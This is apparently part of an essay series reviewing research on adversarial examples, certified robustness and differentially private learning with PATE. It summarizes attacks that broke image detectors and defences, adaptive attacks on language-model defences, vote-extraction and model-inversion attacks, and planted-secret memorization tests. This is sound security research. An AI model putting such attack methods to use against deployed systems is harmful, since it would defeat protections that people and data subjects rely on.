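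The theorem's weak point is $\sigma_k$, whose value for photographs nobody has determined. If it is large, the critical change is plainly visible and the theorem poses no problem for defenders. Dohmatob trained one ordinary network on handwritten digits and saw its accuracy fall slowly and then collapse, as predicted, but an undefended network would do that whether or not the theorem applied. The theorem also covers human beings, who misread pictures too. If photographs met its conditions with a small $\sigma_k$, faint changes would fool people as well.

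Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues (2018) reached a less final conclusion in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They studied two overlapping Gaussian clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. In this setting, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. Learning a robust one is also possible, but the number of examples needed grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$.

Later experiments fit this picture well. Most of them use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists two networks of the same design that Sven Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020. The one trained on extra data had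 a robust accuracy of 65.87%, compared with 57.14% for the other, and was also more accurate on ordinary images.

Wu, Song and colleagues got a bigger effect with artificial images from a generative model in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their network's robust accuracy was 57% with only real training images and 74% when nine tenths of the training images were artificial. This type of network needs a lot of data, which probably enlarges the difference.

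To settle the question of principle, someone would have to measure how tightly real classes of images concentrate, then compare the resulting $\epsilon_k$ with the changes people ignore. So far the impossibility proofs apply only to idealized data, and the evidence from real data suggests that robustness is hard to achieve.

### Do defences survive adaptive attacks?

The first results after mid-2017 were bad for defenders. Several groups had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. A strong attack that ignored the detectors was enough to make six of them perform much worse than their inventors had reported. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack for each detector, searching for images that fooled both it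 and the classifier, and defeated all ten. They counted a detector as defeated only when it did no better than random guessing, even with false alarms allowed on half of all legitimate images.

Five of the ten detectors gave no protection, since the attacker's changes could be as small as before. The best, which randomly switched off parts of the network while it was in use, forced the attacker to make changes 95% larger on CIFAR-10. But the changes needed there were so small to begin with that people still could not tell the attacked images from the originals.

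In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reviewed nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. They found that seven relied on some form of gradient masking, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

One of the two that held up came from Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2017), who had kept adversarial training but replaced the one-step attack with a much stronger one. They wrote the defender's task as a contest:

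$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$, within the limit $\varepsilon$ on every pixel, that most increases the loss $L$. The outer part adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make that worst-case loss as small as possible. The trainer approximates the inner part by taking several small gradient steps from a random starting point and bringing any pixel change that exceeds the limit back within it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation needed for training with the usual ten steps at nine times that of ordinary training.

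Almost every leading model since then has used a version of this method. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 87% | 46% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020, with extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The first row comes from a weaker attack than the others, so it slightly overstates the 2017 model's robustness. Bartoldson's model still led the leaderboard in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Wu's result is higher but comes from a separate paper. For another model, Bunzel (2026) reports 75.28% in *VanillaBench*, while Croce and colleagues list 73.10%. The leaderboard's policy is to use the best attack known for each model, so a stronger attack probably explains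 the lower number.

The best undefended model classifies 99.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Some of its lead over defended models comes from newer and better network designs, but when Bunzel compared defended and undefended models of exactly the same design, the defended ones were still 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on average, depending on the benchmark.

Whether a defence is worth the accuracy it loses on clean inputs depends on how often attacks occur. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow calculated that adversarial logit pairing, then the best defence known on ImageNet, was worthwhile if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks. About a month later, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Athalye cut that defence's accuracy under attack to 0.6%, so it offered almost no protection. The same calculation for Wu's model gives a threshold of about 5%, assuming that the best undefended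 model fails on every attacked image.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far this can go by training networks of many sizes on varying amounts of artificial data and fitting a curve to the results. The curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. They then showed attacked images to people, who also scored about 90%. In the images people got wrong, the attack had altered the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The human study was small, but it suggests that nobody should expect a score of 100% under these rules.

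The older pattern has continued with newer systems. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks had defeated twelve recent defences for language models. Most of these defences had looked nearly unbreakable when their inventors tested them.

Adversarial training with strong attacks is the exception to a long list of failed defenses. Since 2017, attackers have lowered its accuracy by a few points, but they have never made it collapse under the threat model it was built for. The case for it would be stronger if it survived more years of attacks by people who know how it works, but only a proof could rule out a successful attack.

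### Can guarantees scale?

In June 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot described three systems for producing such proofs. The first, built by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella in 2010, could prove that a network gives the same class to every point in a chosen neighbourhood of an input. But it handled only one layer of hidden units (the network's internal computing elements), and was demonstrated on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. In 2016 Xiaowei Huang and colleagues extended the approach to ImageNet classifiers by assuming, among other things, that only some hidden units matter for each input. Their guarantee isn't absolute, because an attacker can still succeed by manipulating a unit that the system ignored.

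Reluplex, by Guy Katz and colleagues (2017), uses a common design in which each unit passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is linear, and standard methods can check whether any point in the neighbourhood changes the answer. But 300 units have about $10^{90}$ on-off patterns, too many to check one by one. Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, which made networks of that size manageable. Image classifiers have far more units, and the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

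A defender doesn't need the exact answer, however. A safe underestimate of the distance to the nearest mistake is enough, and randomized smoothing provides one cheaply. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019) gave the method its standard form. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the top class wins at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other class at most $p_B$, the answer cannot change within a distance

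$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, $R$ is 0.64. The proof works because moving the image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the votes cannot shift far, whatever network is counting them. (Dohmatob's $\epsilon_k$ has nearly the same form, since both results come from the way Gaussian noise spreads in many dimensions.)

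The proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it applies to networks of any size. Certifying each image requires tens of thousands of runs, and there is a small chance, which the defender sets in advance, that the certificate is wrong. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a distance of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by removing the noise with a generative model before classifying.

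The distance is less impressive than the percentage. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly across them, changes each value by a third of one brightness step out of 255. An attack on ImageNet is usually allowed to change every value by up to four steps, which is twelve times as far. Smoothing works on large networks, but the region it guarantees is still small.

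Goodfellow and Papernot had also warned in June 2017 that any such proof holds only around particular inputs, and that no one can list all the legitimate inputs a system will receive. The neighbourhood around each input is also somewhat arbitrary. It is a small, regular shape, chosen because people agree that everything inside it belongs to one class, whereas the true region is larger and irregular. Certificates that covered changes as large as those made by common attacks, on models about as accurate as undefended ones, would show that guarantees can scale, but they would still not cover attacks that use inputs outside the neighbourhood.

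### Is the small-perturbation game the right one?

Goodfellow co-wrote the sharpest criticism of the research he had started. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and could not find one.

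Real attackers mostly have other constraints. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but can crop the picture or add a wide border because the viewers are on the attacker's side. A spammer writes a message from scratch and only needs it to carry the advertisement. Papers often mentioned subtly altered stop signs that fool self-driving cars, but knocking the sign over is easier, works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

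Their simplest counterexample is the "test set attack", in which the attacker keeps sending unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier. On CIFAR-10, Wu's model gets 4.24% of unmodified images wrong, while the best undefended model gets 0.5% wrong, so the attacker would need about an eighth as many tries against Wu's model.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested Madry's model for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. They let the attacker change the background freely as long as the digit stayed clear, and the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle worked too, typically within six tries and without any knowledge of the model.

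In a lecture given shortly before, Goodfellow explains why this happens. The order of moves makes the defender's task hard, but the successful defences had another weakness: they trained directly on the score researchers were measuring. They learned to resist changes up to a set limit per pixel and little else. Attacks that measured the size of a change by adding up the changes to all pixels broke Madry's model, and every certificate then in existence applied to only one such measure. Croce and colleagues later give an example without an attacker. On 1,000 foggy pictures, an ordinary model scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help, though, when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption.

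The defence of the game is that it was never meant to model real attacks. Evaluating a classifier on arbitrary inputs would require people to label each one. If the change to an image is small enough, the new image can keep the original's label, so testing is automatic and takes little effort. Goodfellow called the game the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He had hoped that methods that won the game would also work on inputs that are harder to test, but he told his audience that the outcome so far was disappointing.

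Their article also records a disagreement between Goodfellow and his co-authors, who held that a model with more mistakes should be easier to attack. Goodfellow answered that security depends on how easily an attacker can find a mistake, repeat it and transfer it to other models. The fast gradient sign method lets anyone find mistakes in one step, even though those mistakes make up a vanishingly small share of all possible inputs. On this view, a defence that adds a few ordinary errors but removes the easily found ones can still be worth having.

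Goodfellow's argument is the stronger one, but it doesn't make the game a valid measure of security. The game needs fixing even as basic research. Goodfellow wanted the limit on changes to be as large as possible without altering what the picture shows, but Bartoldson's human study suggests that the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is too large for about one attacked image in ten. The game would be worthwhile if a defence developed under its rules also worked against attackers who ignore them. Testing that requires a benchmark based on what real attackers do. In 2018, Goodfellow named such a benchmark as one of the most useful contributions anyone could make to the field.

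## The claim that privacy and learning are allies

In *Privacy and machine learning*, published in April 2018, Papernot and Goodfellow argued that the goals of privacy and accuracy largely coincide, although builders of learning systems usually expect privacy to reduce accuracy. A medical model should learn that smokers are more likely to have heart disease, but not that a patient called Jane Smith has it. If the model memorizes Jane's record, someone who inspects the model may discover her diagnosis. The model may also do worse on patients who resemble Jane, because it treats her case as a rule. This second fault is a form of overfitting, which engineers reduce with regularizers, constraints that stop a model from following its examples too closely. Papernot and Goodfellow expected privacy guarantees to work as regularizers too.

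### A definition of privacy

Removing names from a dataset protects people only until an attacker finds a second dataset to compare it with. Netflix released film ratings without the raters' names for its Netflix Prize contest. Researchers matched some of these records to ratings the same people had posted publicly on the Internet Movie Database. If Jane had given three films the same ratings on both sites, the researchers could pick out her Netflix record and read the ratings she had never made public.

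Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, avoids having to guess what an attacker knows. It requires some randomness in the training procedure $A$, and compares two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record. For every set $O$ of possible results,

$$P\big(A(D_1) \in O\big) - \delta \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P\big(A(D_2) \in O\big)$$

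The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and $\delta$ is the tiny probability that the guarantee fails. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a result that had a 10% chance without Jane's record has at most about an 11% chance with it, so someone who sees that result learns very little about her. The protection weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. The two probabilities may differ by a factor of 7 at $\varepsilon = 2$ and by a factor of 3,000 at $\varepsilon = 8$.

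### How PATE works

The essay's method, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), comes from *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), by Papernot, Abadi, Goodfellow and colleagues.

The trainer splits the private records into parts that don't overlap, so Jane's record is in only one of them. The trainer then trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each part. The teachers can be any kind of model. When there is a new input to label, each teacher votes for a class. The trainer counts the votes, adds random noise to each count and reveals only the class with the highest noisy count. Jane's record can affect only one teacher, so it can move at most one vote from one class to another.

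The teachers' parameters may contain details of the private records, so the trainer can't publish them. Each of the teachers' answers also reveals slightly more about the records, so the trainer would eventually have to stop allowing queries. Instead, the trainer uses the teachers to label a limited number of public inputs and trains a new model, the student, on those labels. The trainer can then discard the teachers and the private data. Users can query the student as often as they like, and even an attacker who reads its parameters can recover at most the noisy labels. The method needs public inputs that resemble the private ones.

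Papernot and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with 250 teachers that each trained on about 240 images. The average teacher was 83.86% accurate and the noisy vote 93.18%, yet a student with only 100 labels from the teachers reached 98.00%. The student was more accurate than its teachers because it also learned from thousands of unlabelled images.

### What an answer costs

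The essay's demonstration uses the same 250 teachers and adds Laplace noise with a scale of 20, which moves each count up or down by 20 votes on average. (The essay gives the scale as 1/20, which is the inverse.) If there are two classes and the winner leads by $d$ votes, the noise reverses the result with probability

$$\frac{2 + d/20}{4}\; e^{-d/20}$$

For a vote of 240 to 10 this is about 0.00003, and for a vote of 130 to 120 it is about 0.38.

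Suppose Jane's record makes one teacher switch from the majority to the minority. In the lopsided vote, the lead shrinks from 230 to 228, and the majority's chance of winning falls by about three in a million. In the close vote, the lead shrinks from 10 to 8, and the majority's chance falls from 62% to 60%. An attacker who sees the answer learns almost nothing about Jane in the lopsided case and a little in the close one.

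Each answer has a privacy loss of at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$, whatever the votes. (Papernot and colleagues give 0.05 when they describe their experiments, but their theorem implies 0.1, the value in the essay's code.) Adding these limits for 1,000 answers gives 100, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy. A standard theorem about repeated answers lowers the limit to about 26, because the privacy losses are random and partly cancel out.

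The largest reduction in $\varepsilon$ comes from looking at how the teachers actually voted. When nearly all of them agree, the answer would almost certainly have been the same without Jane, so the analysis adds almost nothing to $\varepsilon$ for it. This lowers the total for 1,000 answers to 8.03 on MNIST. But the total now depends on the private data, so publishing it leaks information too. The trainer has to add noise to $\varepsilon$ before publishing it, a step the 2016 figures leave out.

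### Refusing contested questions

If close votes use up most of the privacy budget, the system can withhold their results. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) does this with the Confident Aggregator, which adds noise to the winning class's vote count and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. If it does, the aggregator holds the usual noisy vote, and if not, the student gets no label for that input. The check needs its own noise because it also uses the private votes.

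A close vote also suggests that the teachers don't know the answer, so the labels that cost the most privacy are the ones most likely to be wrong. Leaving them out saves budget and gives the student better labels. The 2018 paper also replaced Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which is less likely to produce the extreme values that overturn a clear majority. These are the results on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

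| Data | Method | Labels from teachers | ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original PATE | 100 | 2.04 | 98.00% | 99.18% |
| MNIST | Original PATE | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.10% | 99.18% |
| MNIST | Confident Aggregator | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Original PATE | 500 | 5.04 | 82.72% | 92.80% |
| SVHN | Original PATE | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.66% | 92.80% |
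| SVHN | Confident Aggregator | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |

The filter is cruder than the essay's description suggests. On MNIST, the threshold was 200 votes and the noise in the check had a standard deviation of 150. An input on which 240 teachers agree would pass about 61% of the time, and one on which only 130 agree would pass about 32% of the time.

Papernot and colleagues report that, in some experiments, students trained on private labels almost always beat students trained on the same number of ordinary labels. This is the best evidence that privacy and learning are allies, but the benefit seems to come from dropping doubtful labels, which a trainer who didn't care about privacy could also do without adding noise. The improvement in the table is over an earlier private method, and every private student is still less accurate than the model trained without privacy.

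### Rare cases

The most serious objection to the essay's thesis comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. On this definition, a model has memorized an example's label if it predicts the label well when the example is in the training data and badly when it is not:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \text{ with } i] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \text{ without } i]$$

Here $h$ is the trained model, $x_i$ the example and $y_i$ its label. For example, a dataset of bird photographs may show many species from many angles but contain only one picture of a given kind. The learning algorithm can't distinguish an outlier from the first of many similar pictures that will appear in use. To do well on the kinds that recur, it has to memorize the outliers as well.

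Feldman proved that a model's expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least a fixed amount for each training example it gets wrong that is the only one of its kind. Suppose there are 50,000 kinds of input, the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, and the training data contains 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. If a model learns nothing from them and guesses among ten classes for inputs of those kinds, its error rate is about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible model's, which is about 15%.

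If Jane is the only patient in the data with her rare symptoms, a model that doesn't learn from her record will do worse on the next patient like her. Papernot and Goodfellow had claimed the opposite, but experiments support Feldman's account. When Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang removed memorized images from the training data, accuracy fell significantly, and they found many pairs in which the model needed one unusual training image to classify a similar test image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports supporting results for text, but warns that memorization can do harm when many labels are wrong.

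The theorem explains only part of PATE's lost accuracy. If an example's label can't be guessed from the other data, a private model with ten classes predicts it correctly with probability at most about $e^{\varepsilon}/10$. At the Confident Aggregator's $\varepsilon$ of 1.97 on MNIST, this limit is 72%. When $\varepsilon$ is above 2.3, the limit exceeds 100%, so it can't explain the accuracy gap on SVHN, where $\varepsilon$ is 4.96. Feldman also cites an accuracy of 82.7% for PATE on SVHN, although the 2018 paper had already reported 91.6%.

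The best defense of the essay's claim is that most patients have others like them in the data. Feldman agrees that when the data contains many similar examples, the model can infer the right label from them, and memorizing an odd one is unnecessary and sometimes harmful. More data also reduces the accuracy lost to privacy. In one of Feldman's calculations, with 5,000 kinds of input, a limit on memorization equivalent to $\varepsilon \approx 1.8$ adds 3.5 percentage points of error with 10,000 examples and 1.5 points with 50,000.

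The link to overfitting is harder to defend, and some of the evidence against it comes from Goodfellow. In a 2018 workshop talk, *Scalable PATE The Secret Sharer*, he presented experiments by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who had planted secrets such as social security numbers in the training text of language models. They measured how highly each model ranked the true number among all the possible ones. The models memorized the secrets early in training, before they began to overfit, and the more accurate designs memorized more. Ordinary regularizers such as weight decay and dropout didn't prevent this, but differential privacy did. Privately trained models do have a small gap between their training and test accuracy, which is what a regularizer is meant to achieve, but their test accuracy is lower than that of ordinary models.

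### Who loses the accuracy

An average can hide large drops in accuracy for small groups. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) studied differentially private stochastic gradient descent, the main alternative to PATE. This method computes a separate gradient for each training example, shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, and adds noise to the sum before adjusting the model.

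They cut the number of 8s in MNIST from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary model still got 97% of 8s right, compared with 99% of 2s. A private model with $\varepsilon = 6.23$ got 98% of 2s right but only 77% of 8s. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s, and early in training their average gradient was at least four times as long as those of the common digits. Shortening the gradients therefore removed much of what the model could have learned from the 8s, and the noise obscured much of the rest. With shortening but no noise, accuracy on 8s was 93%.

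A private model that classified faces by gender also lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training images, than on lighter-skinned ones. Group size isn't the only factor, though. Reptiles were relatively rare in a collection of wildlife photographs, but the private model still classified them well.

PATE has a similar weakness, although it doesn't shorten gradients. Teachers trained on few examples of a group tend to disagree about its labels, so noise changes more of them. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023) shows that, for a common type of loss, the noise alters the student's training in proportion to the labels it changes. The Confident Aggregator reduces the number of wrong labels by withholding contested ones, which may leave the student with few examples of the group. Papernot and colleagues met this problem with images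 of 150 printed symbols, some at least five times as common as others. Their student reached 75.5% accuracy, against 82.2% without privacy, and they suspected that the imbalance and mislabelled images were to blame.

In the essay's defence, small groups also have the most to gain from privacy, because attacks that exploit memorized data harm them more, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note in their review of earlier work. A hospital could collect more records from such a group or, as Feldman suggests, accept a larger $\varepsilon$ for it. But a larger $\varepsilon$ weakens the group's privacy, so of the two, only the extra records would help both privacy and accuracy.

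### Leaking the votes

Wang, Schuster and colleagues, including Papernot, found a leak that the noise itself makes possible (*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, 2022). Their attacker sends the teachers the same input thousands of times. The noise is different each time, so the answers vary, and their frequencies reveal the votes. In the two-class example above, answers that split 62 to 38 imply a lead of 10 votes.

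More noise helps this attacker. When 240 of 250 teachers agree, noise with a scale of 20 almost never changes the answer, so the attacker learns little about the size of the lead even from 10,000 queries. Noise with a scale of 100 changes the answer about 11% of the time, often enough to measure the lead accurately. Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 30 sets of votes from the PATE experiments and, within PATE's usual privacy budgets, miscounted on average 11% of the votes on MNIST and 5% on SVHN.

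Vote counts can reveal things that the model was never meant to predict. Wang and colleagues trained 250 teachers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, after removing the columns about education. People with doctorates made up about 1% of the data, and the teachers disagreed more about them. In a test set where half the people had doctorates, the team guessed that anyone with less than 75% agreement had one, and 75% of those guesses were right.

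The attack exposes the person whose record someone submits. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't break differential privacy, which protects the people in the training data. The essay's design protects well against the attack because the public queries only the student, never the teachers. The attack matters where a company lets customers query the teachers directly. Such a company could store its answer to each input and repeat it, but attackers could change the input slightly so that it no longer matched the stored one.

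PATE is also vulnerable to poisoning. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that PATE's variants assume honest teachers, so an attacker who controls several teachers could do much more damage.

### What privacy costs now

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Developers more often use differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which leaves the much larger body of pretraining text unprotected, according to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025). Çelebi (2025), in *Google releases VaultGemma 1B with differential privacy*, gives the model's privacy guarantee as $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ with $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$.

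That is a strong guarantee for a language model, but it covers only one training sequence (a stretch of text) at a time. If a person's details appear in ten sequences, the formal bound for that person rises to $\varepsilon = 20$, which guarantees almost no privacy.

The accuracy cost is still considerable. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares VaultGemma with two ordinary models, using a score for the percentage of factual statements in a model's text that are correct:

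| Test set | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | VaultGemma, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Science | 50.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Pretraining | 26.6 | 22.0 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma scores 5 to 11 points below Gemma 3 and, on science, barely above GPT-2, a model from 2019. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because Google trained VaultGemma on the data mixture of the older Gemma 2 series. Still, Google acknowledges in its report that private models remain less useful. In *VaultGemma*, the company's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the added noise makes training less stable. Few people would use a regularizer that reduced accuracy this much, so in 2026 developers still choose differential privacy for its guarantee.

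### Privacy and robustness

Privacy may also conflict with resistance to adversarial examples, the subject of the earlier essays. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, studied attackers who have a face-recognition model's parameters and use an image generator to reconstruct the faces it learned to recognise. The researchers compared 13 ways of training such a model, including nine privacy defences and two strengths of adversarial training.

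Several defences had looked good only because researchers had tested them with a fixed attack. For one defence, simple changes to the attack raised the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person from 10.5% to 69.2%. With the stronger attacks, models that better resisted adversarial examples generally leaked more recognisable faces. Smith and colleagues suggest that a robust model relies on features people can see, such as the shape of a face, and that an attacker needs these same features to produce a likeness.

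The evidence is a correlation among face-recognition models, and none of the 13 training methods was differentially private, so the correlation doesn't test the essay's thesis directly. But the usual form of differential privacy wouldn't necessarily stop this attack, because it limits the influence of a single photograph, while the attacker reconstructs what many photographs of the same person have in common.
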